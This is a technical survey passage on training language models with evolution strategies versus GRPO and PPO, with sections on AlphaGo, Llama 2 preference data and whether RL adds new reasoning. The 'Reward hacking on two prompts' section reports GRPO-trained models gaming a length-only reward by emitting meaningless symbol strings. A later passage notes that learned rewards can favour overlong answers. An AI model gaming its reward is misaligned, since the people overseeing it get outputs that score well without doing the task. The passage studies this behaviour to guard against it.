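The evolution strategy took 11 hours to train a simulated humanoid to walk on one 18-core machine, and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores. The total computation rose only from about 200 core-hours to 240. The method was fast because it spread well over many processors, but it still needed a great deal of simulated experience.

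Some of the humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which the researchers had never seen with TRPO. They took this as a sign that noise in the parameters explores differently from noise in the actions, but they didn't count how often each gait appeared. More varied behaviour would give people more to choose between when they compare clips, but it would also lead the agent more often into behaviour that a learned reward has not yet covered.

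### Evolutionary search with preferences

Researchers had already used preferences to guide evolutionary search on much smaller problems. In 2011, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had a robot demonstrate a policy, which an expert then ranked against earlier ones. They used the rankings to fit an estimate of a policy's value, then searched for a new policy with a high estimated value. Their 2012 follow-up, APRIL, chose each new policy partly for how informative its ranking would be. About two dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for driving an underpowered car out of a valley and for scheduling a simulated cancer treatment.

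In 2014, Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues searched for policies without learning a reward. An evolution strategy proposed candidate policies, and a "racing" algorithm compared their runs in pairs until it had identified the best candidates with statistical confidence. This protects the search from lucky runs but can take many comparisons. By a standard bound, it takes about 180 comparisons to establish with 95% confidence that a policy with a 60% win rate is better than its rival, and the new candidates in the next round need comparisons of their own. APRIL could reuse answers from earlier rounds because it had fitted a value estimate to them.

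### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu and colleagues tested their full-parameter evolution strategy for language models mainly on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, the model can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A program checks the answer, so the experiment uses no human comparisons or learned reward.

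In each round, 30 noisy copies of the model answered the same 200 training problems. The copies always chose their most likely token, so any difference in their scores came from the noise in the parameters. Over 500 rounds, the copies produced 3 million responses (30 × 200 × 500). Qiu and colleagues stopped the competing methods after the same number of responses.

The competitors were PPO and GRPO, the two most common policy-gradient methods for language models. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO does without one and scores each response relative to its group:

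$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has $\hat A=1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. Both methods then maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_i\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of the sampled tokens under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a good response by more than 20% brings no further gain in that update, so a few lucky samples can't move the policy very far.

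The February 2026 revision of the paper compares evolution strategies with both the original versions of GRPO and stronger ones. One of the stronger versions, Dr.GRPO, drops the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test problems, and each GRPO column shows the better of two results.

| Model | Before training | PPO | Original GRPO | GRPO or Dr.GRPO in a newer library | Evolution strategy |
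|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy won on all seven models, using the same settings each time. Its average lead over GRPO fell from 14.5 points to 7.1 when the researchers used the newer library, and its lead on the smallest model fell from 13.9 points to 0.9. The researchers had searched for good settings for PPO and the original GRPO on each model, but their appendix describes standard default settings for the newer library. Tuning these settings might have narrowed the gap further.

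The revision also adds experiments on mathematics and puzzles. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model averaged 26.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Three versions trained with the evolution strategy averaged between 45.6% and 48.3%, and three published models trained by reinforcement learning averaged between 40.8% and 49.6%. The researchers did not equalise the budgets in this comparison, and one of the published models was trained on different problems. The evolution strategy also raised accuracy from 0.2% to 29.5% on a version of ARC-AGI and from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku, but the researchers ran no competing method on either puzzle.

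In their slides for the 2026 ICML conference, Qiu and colleagues list inference-only training, robustness, stability across runs, insensitivity to settings and less reward hacking as the advantages of evolution strategies, but they do not list sample efficiency.

### Reward hacking on two prompts

The claim about reward hacking, meaning high scores from behaviour nobody wanted, comes from an experiment on short answers. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the reward

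$$R=-\big|\text{length of the response}-\text{length of the shortest correct answer}\big|$$

This reward does not depend on whether the response is correct. For the prompt "Name one primary color", which has the reference answer "Red", any three characters receive the maximum reward. The researchers trained the model on only two prompts and tested it on eight others.

Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the KL penalty was absent or very weak. A slightly stronger penalty stopped this. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even though it used no penalty. The table shows rescaled rewards, where 1 is the best possible, with standard deviations over four runs.

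| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 |
| Evolution strategy, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 |
| GRPO, KL penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 |
| GRPO, KL penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 |

At similar rewards, the evolution strategy stayed closer to the original model and varied less between runs. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times larger, but they compared the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable evolution strategy setting. For the two settings with the highest rewards, the ratio is just under 5.

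They suggest that an evolution strategy is less likely to learn a trick that exploits the reward because it maximises the average score of many models with similar parameters. A trick that works only for one exact set of parameters would raise that average very little. Policy gradients also sample randomly at every token, which gives them more chances to find a single rewarding symbol. Both explanations are plausible, but one reward and two training prompts are limited evidence for a general claim.

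### A replication in which GRPO won

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks: Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. They used Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy, and gave both it and GRPO 200 problems and 30 responses to each problem per round. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by about three or four points. The exception was the Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the evolution strategy scored 1.4 points higher.

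Two of these comparisons used the same models and task as the original paper:

| Countdown accuracy | Evolution strategy, Qiu and colleagues | Best policy gradient, same paper | Evolution strategy, Abdi and colleagues | GRPO, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.3 | 31.0 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On the Qwen model, the evolution strategy scored almost 16 points higher in Abdi and colleagues' paper than in the earlier one, a far larger difference than either paper found between methods. Abdi and colleagues had changed the number format for the parameters and added the model's chat template to the prompts. On the Llama model, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both papers, while GRPO's accuracy more than doubled. Implementation therefore mattered more than the choice of method, and neither paper establishes which method is more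 sample efficient on Countdown.

### Equal accuracy from fifteen times as many responses

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used evolution strategies and policy gradients to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and reading comprehension (BoolQ). Both methods used 200 training problems per task and no KL penalty.

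| Accuracy | Countdown | Mathematics | Chemistry | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 83.7 |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 86.6 |
| Evolution strategy, 100 rounds | 75.1 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 87.2 |
| Evolution strategy, 300 rounds | 78.6 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 88.1 |

After 300 rounds, the evolution strategy was ahead of GRPO on all four tasks, but it had sampled about 45 times as many responses. GRPO took 80 steps with about 63 problems per step and 8 responses per problem, or roughly 40,000 responses. The evolution strategy sampled 600,000 responses in 100 rounds, about 15 times as many as GRPO, and 1.8 million in 300 rounds.

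The gap in computation was smaller because Hoy and colleagues estimate that GRPO uses four times as much computation per response, since it also runs the response through a reference model and backpropagates. The evolution strategy still used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO over 100 rounds and 11 times as much over 300. The experiment shows that an evolution strategy can reach the same accuracy as GRPO, but with more interactions and more computation.

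Some independent evidence supports the claim that evolution strategies are steadier. Over three random seeds, accuracy after Countdown training had a standard deviation of 0.7 points with the evolution strategy and 4.9 with GRPO. Part of this difference probably came from measurement, since the untrained model's accuracy also varied more in the GRPO runs.

### Equal computation and repeated attempts

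In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, matching the two on computation. They gave the evolution strategy 32 noisy copies and GRPO 8 responses per problem, so the evolution strategy sampled four times as many responses. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth, a small DeepSeek reasoning model, on harder mathematics. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 over six tasks for the first three models and over four mathematics tests for the fourth.

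| Model | Start, pass@1 | GRPO | Evolution strategy | Start, pass@32 | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

All four models got the answer right in one attempt (pass@1) more often after training with GRPO than with the evolution strategy, although GRPO sampled a quarter as many responses. On GSM8K itself, GRPO raised the smallest model's pass@1 by 7.8 points, compared with 2.9 for the evolution strategy. The evolution strategy slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1.

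With 32 attempts, the evolution strategy led every time, by 0.9 to 3.4 points. In 15 of the 18 comparisons that followed GSM8K training, models trained with GRPO did worse than the starting model at both 16 and 32 attempts. This is probably because GRPO concentrates probability on responses that already do well, so the model tries fewer approaches. When Ba and colleagues tracked the smallest model on a set of science questions, the variety of its output fell sharply under GRPO but barely changed under the evolution strategy.

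They also offer a theoretical reason, which is that a varied population of noisy copies covers more problems than a single policy with the same average success rate. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time. If each tries once, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-0.1\times0.9=91\%$. For two attempts by a single policy with the same 50% average, it is $1-0.5^2=75\%$. But training ends with one model, and the proof that this model has the same advantage also assumes that its success rates stay close to those of the best-scoring copies.

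Training with one method and then the other can combine some of their strengths. On the mathematics tests, spending half the budget on the evolution strategy and then half on GRPO gave a pass@1 of 52.3% and a pass@32 of 79.2%. For the Llama model, the same order gave a pass@32 of 76.5%, lower than with either method alone.

Ba and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer copies. Cutting the number of copies from 64 to 16 lowered the average training reward by 0.035 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model but by only 0.003 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model was already scoring about 0.9 out of 1, however, which left less room for differences. Mirrored pairs of copies, which Salimans and colleagues used to reduce noise, gave no benefit on GSM8K.

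The comparisons disagree partly because each held something different equal:

| Experiment | What the researchers held equal | Data used by the evolution strategy, relative to the policy gradient | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and colleagues, robots | Score reached | 0.3 to 7.9 times | Equal by design |
| Salimans and colleagues, Atari | Computation, roughly | 3 times | Policy gradient on 28 games, evolution strategy on 23 |
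| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown | Responses | Equal | Evolution strategy on 7 of 7 models |
| Abdi and colleagues | Responses per round | Equal per round | GRPO in 7 of 8 comparisons |
| Hoy and colleagues | Training problems | 15 or 45 times | Evolution strategy on 4 of 4 tasks after 300 rounds |
| Ba and colleagues | Computation | 4 times per problem | GRPO at one attempt, evolution strategy at 32 |

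### Drift and forgetting

In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the evolution strategy changed the parameters about 100 times as much as GRPO did. Most of this movement was a random walk, and its length follows from three steps:

1. Take a parameter that has no effect on the reward. One update changes it by $\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i Z_i\epsilon_i$, where the $\epsilon_i$ are its random noise and the $Z_i$ are the copies' scores, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of this change is $\alpha^2/N$.
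2. Different rounds use independent noise, so after $T$ rounds the variance is $\alpha^2T/N$.
3. Adding up over $d$ such parameters gives the expected squared distance from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

With $\alpha=0.00075$, $N=30$ and 4.02 billion parameters, the formula predicts a distance of 86.8 after 100 rounds and 173.6 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0, although the formula has no fitted constants and assumes that no parameter matters. After the same numbers of rounds, GRPO had moved 1.0 and 1.8.

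The two methods changed the parameters in almost perpendicular directions, but models on the straight line between the two solutions were about as accurate as the solutions themselves. The task evidently constrains few directions, and the evolution strategy drifts freely in the rest. By the formula, doubling the number of copies halves the squared drift but also doubles the number of responses in each round.

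Researchers disagree about whether this drift does damage. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The comparison was slightly unfair because only GRPO had a KL penalty in these runs.

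Hoy and colleagues removed the penalty and trained one model on their four tasks in turn. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Instruction-following scores rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. These runs used 100 rounds per task; with 300, the model lost much more of what it had learned on earlier tasks.

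Ba and colleagues found little forgetting, even though their evolution strategy also moved the parameters more than 40 times as far as GRPO. After GSM8K training, average pass@1 on the five other tasks changed by between −0.5 and +1.5 points, depending on the model. When they reversed all the small parameter changes, which made up 78% to 93% of the total at one threshold, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly the same. Most of the drift therefore contributed little to what the models had learned.

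They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues had trained on the same 200 problems for hundreds of rounds. Overfitting could be the cause, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, lengths and tests, and nobody has varied the number of training problems alone. Stopping once the target score levels off should help whether or not overfitting was the cause. In Abdi and colleagues' run, it would have avoided about 300 rounds that reduced HellaSwag accuracy and barely improved Countdown scores.

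### Low-rank search and learned rewards

A full-parameter evolution strategy needs a new random number for every parameter of every copy. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means 16.8 million numbers. The low-rank version by Sarkar and colleagues, whose large populations came up earlier, builds the noise from two thin matrices, $E=AB^\top$. With one column in each, this takes 8,192 random numbers. The copies can also share most of the calculation, because

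$$(W+\sigma AB^\top)x=Wx+\sigma A(B^\top x)$$

and the product with the unmodified matrix $W$ is ordinary batched work. The sum of many such updates can still change the matrix in many directions. This makes each response cheaper to produce, but doesn't by itself reduce the number of responses needed.

ESSA, by Korotyshova and colleagues, reduces the number of parameters the evolution strategy searches over. It starts with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model, and splits each one into fixed directions and a short list of strengths called singular values. The evolution strategy changes only the singular values, so an adapter of rank 8 has 8 numbers to search over, however large the matrix it modifies.

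ESSA's two tasks with learned reward models are also the closest test of preference-based reinforcement learning against evolution strategies. But if the evolution strategy searches over a few strengths while a policy gradient trains whole adapters, a difference in results could come from the smaller search space rather than the optimiser.

A cleaner test would give both optimisers the same parameters and the same learned reward, and track a separate true score, as Gao and colleagues did for reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling. The short-answer experiment can't replace this test, because a learned reward may have different kinds of errors. Evolution strategies average over noisy copies of a model, which weakens a trick that only a few copies can perform. But if a reward model overrates long answers, nearly all the copies of a long-winded model will receive the extra reward, and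 averaging won't weaken the bias towards long answers.

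## Records of large systems trained past human data

A developer usually trains its largest system once, using every improvement available. The training record shows what the system achieved and how many games, demonstrations or comparisons it used. It rarely shows which part of the method produced the result, because the developer did not retrain the system without that part.

### AlphaGo began with human games

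Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how the AI lab DeepMind built AlphaGo:

1. A policy network cloned moves from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an online server. It predicted the human move in new positions 57% of the time.
2. REINFORCE improved a copy of this network through 10,000 batches of 128 games against earlier versions of itself, or 1.28 million games.
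3. The improved policy played another 30 million games against itself. A value network learned to predict the winner, using one position from each game.
4. During a match, a tree search looked ahead from the current position. The policy network suggested which moves to examine, and the value network and fast simulated games judged the results.

The policy improved by reinforcement learning won over 80% of its games against the behavioural clone. This is the cleanest comparison in the record because the two networks had the same design and reinforcement learning started from the clone's parameters.

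However, the improved policy probably didn't become stronger than the human players it learned from. Without search, it won 85% of games against Pachi, a program ranked at amateur 2 dan. The paper's conversion from win rates to ranks puts the policy at roughly 3 dan, while the human players in the data ranked from 6 to 9 dan. Only the complete system, with search, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.

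In AlphaGo's search, the policy cloned from human games worked better than the stronger policy trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, worked better when it learned from the stronger policy's games.

Self-play also provided far more data. A value network trained on the human games memorised their outcomes, with a squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. For a network trained on 30 million self-play games, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

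### AlphaGo Zero used none

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a random network and the rules of the game. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, repeats three steps:

1. In each position, a tree search guided by the current network runs 1,600 simulations. The more often the search visits a move, the higher the probability $\pi$ it gives that move.
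2. The program plays moves according to these probabilities until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner, $z$.
3. The network, which outputs move probabilities $p$ and a predicted winner $v$, trains to minimise

$$(z-v)^2-\pi^\top\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the parameters small. The middle term is the log-loss used in behavioural cloning, with the network's own search as the demonstrator. A perfect copy would only match its demonstrator, but the search is stronger than the network and improves along with it. After training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

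| Run | Self-play games | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol |
| Larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 |

AlphaGo Zero needed no human demonstrations, but even its smaller training run used 30 times as many games as AlphaGo's human dataset contained. Assuming about 150 moves a game, that run involved roughly a trillion search simulations.

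The researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. As in the earlier example of the chess player who blunders, better imitation and better play can come apart. (The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The text favours the human-trained one, but the table of errors favours the self-taught one.)

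### What the Go matches leave open

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) list several differences from earlier versions but credit the new learning algorithm with making the system much more powerful. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee can't establish this, because the network's design had also changed. When the researchers trained four designs on the same self-play games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The final gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee was 1,446 points.

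AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. It was 327 Elo points weaker, but it also used hand-designed inputs and simulated games, which AlphaGo Zero did not. These results show that human games were unnecessary for superhuman play, but not that starting from them was harmful.

The result also depended on an exact, automatic reward. The rules of Go determine who won, however strange the moves were, so more search can't exploit an error in the score. A reward learned from people is inexact and requires human judgements. Automatic scoring also made frequent testing practical. After every 1,000 updates, a new network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. Over the smaller run's 700,000 updates, that is about 280,000 test games without a human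 judgement.

### Over a million comparisons for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes large-scale preference training. Meta first collected 27,540 demonstrations, because it had found that a small, careful set worked better than millions of public examples. The researchers then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model cloned from these demonstrations. The model's answers were often competitive, so the researchers shifted the annotators' effort to comparing answers.

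Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 for every demonstration. At the rates that Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimated for book passages, the comparisons would take about 42,500 hours and the demonstrations about 3,000. These figures are rough because conversations may take more or less time than summaries.

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Each round needed comparisons of the latest model's responses, because the reward model's accuracy could quickly fall on unfamiliar responses. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on only 63% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. It agreed on 81% when annotators called one response significantly better, and on 55% when they saw almost no difference. Accuracy was still rising as the researchers added data.

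*Llama 2* also makes a broader claim about why preference training works. A model trained by behavioural cloning learns its annotators' poor answers along with their good ones, and it can write no better than the best annotator. A model trained on preferences can try responses that no annotator would have written, and people can still tell which of two responses is better, much as they can judge art they couldn't make.

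This claim agrees with the theory of learned rewards, although the demonstrators' skill is not a strict ceiling for a clone, which can sometimes average out their mistakes. But the paper presents the claim as a hypothesis, and its training record can't test it because Meta didn't train another model on 42,500 hours' worth of extra demonstrations. The summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is stronger evidence, because people directly compared the model's summaries with the demonstrators' own.

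### The move to program-checked rewards

Since *Llama 2*, developers have increasingly trained models on tasks where a program can check the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this training as central to reasoning systems from 2024 to 2026, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to train such models after pretraining.

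Another textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), notes that DeepSeek's method also reduces the need for demonstrations. In the "zero" setting, reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained base model, without any supervised fine-tuning. For coding and visual reasoning, open projects usually still start from a fine-tuned model because training is otherwise unstable.

These are outside descriptions of common practice, so they don't show how much human data any particular company uses. A checker also covers only part of what a general assistant does. It can confirm the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a condolence letter is tactful.

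### New solutions or more frequent ones

Program-checked rewards let researchers test whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k up to 1,024. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training raises its success rate per attempt to 60%, pass@1 improves greatly but pass@256 barely changes.

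In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one of Yue and colleagues' own runs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
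|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Two other checks supported the same conclusion. On 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, though this test covered only two problems.

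Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. In GSM8K, at least one attempt had valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems.

The evidence that training adds few new solutions is stronger than the evidence that it removes many. Pass@256 on the easier MATH500 test rose slightly with all six algorithms, from 96.2% before training to between 96.4% and 97.4% after. The clear decline came in the longer run, which used 128 problems per step and so went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones, so overfitting may have contributed to the decline.

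By contrast, a Qwen model trained to copy the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, outperformed its base model however many attempts the models were given. Demonstrations can therefore teach a small model solutions it would rarely find on its own, if a better demonstrator exists. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained partly by reinforcement learning.

### Longer training and the evidence of 2026

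Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually let a model surpass its base model. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged training leads to more diverse reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training on a planned sequence of problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning improves small skills the model can already practise, then combines them into solutions that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem has two independent parts, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, so its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 2.5%. If training on separate exercises raises each skill to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 81% of the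 time. But the base model would have a 99% chance of solving it at least once in about 46,000 attempts, so whether the solution counts as new depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets.

Other work supports Yue and colleagues. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the questions that models could answer before and after training, and found more losses than gains at the numbers of attempts they tested. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) examines how much training it takes to solve problems with more steps, and finds that problems with the same number of steps take disproportionately more training when they use a richer logic.

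In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located much of the gain in a small number of word choices. They generated text from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Wherever its most likely next token differed from that of a version trained with GRPO, they used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. The table shows accuracy on 120 AIME problems:

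| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7 |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The mixed method recovered 90.5% of the gain, and its responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's because a borrowed token can redirect everything that follows. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't have to reduce variety as much as GRPO did here. But the mixed method runs both models at every step, so its advantage holds for equal numbers of attempts, not equal computation.

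The evidence so far favours amplification for short training runs on small open models. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish a limit for the largest systems. The optimiser also matters, since evolution strategies preserved pass@32 better than GRPO did in Ba and colleagues' experiments.

### Why exploration depends on the answer

If reinforcement learning mainly raises the frequency of solutions the base model already produces, its benefit is reliability. This is valuable when a user sees only one response, but someone with a reliable checker could get many of the same solutions by sampling the base model repeatedly. Comparisons would be most useful for ranking responses the model already gives fairly often. A fixed set of comparisons might be enough, because training wouldn't move the policy far from the responses people had judged.

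To find new solutions, a policy must first produce them. Asghari and colleagues' exploration method chose the most informative pair from 16 responses. If a good response appears once in 10,000 samples, a set of 16 contains it 0.16% of the time, and no rule for choosing pairs can select it from the other sets. Reaching such responses requires easier practice problems, better demonstrations or a different way of generating attempts, as well as fresh comparisons of the new behaviour.

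Yue and colleagues explain the contrast with Go in similar terms. A Go program chooses among at most 362 moves and can learn from random play. A language model has vastly more possible responses, nearly all of them nonsense, so it needs pretraining to get any reward, but pretraining also limits which responses it tries.

This limit should carry over to learned rewards, because the policy still learns only from responses it samples. Some loss of variety carries over too. In *Llama 2*, preference training made repeated answers to the same factual question more alike, though it preserved more variety for creative requests.

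The size of the effect may differ. A checker that only marks attempts right or wrong gives no guidance when every attempt fails, but a person can still say which of two failures came closer, as people did in Enduro. A reward learned from such comparisons might therefore lead a policy to solutions that the checker could not. It might also lead the policy into "reward pits" like those in the Atari experiments.

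Pass@k is also harder to interpret with a learned reward. One correct answer in 256 attempts shows that a model can solve a mathematics problem, but with a summary, someone has to decide what counts as a success. If a reward model picks the best of 256 summaries, it may pick the one it overrates most.
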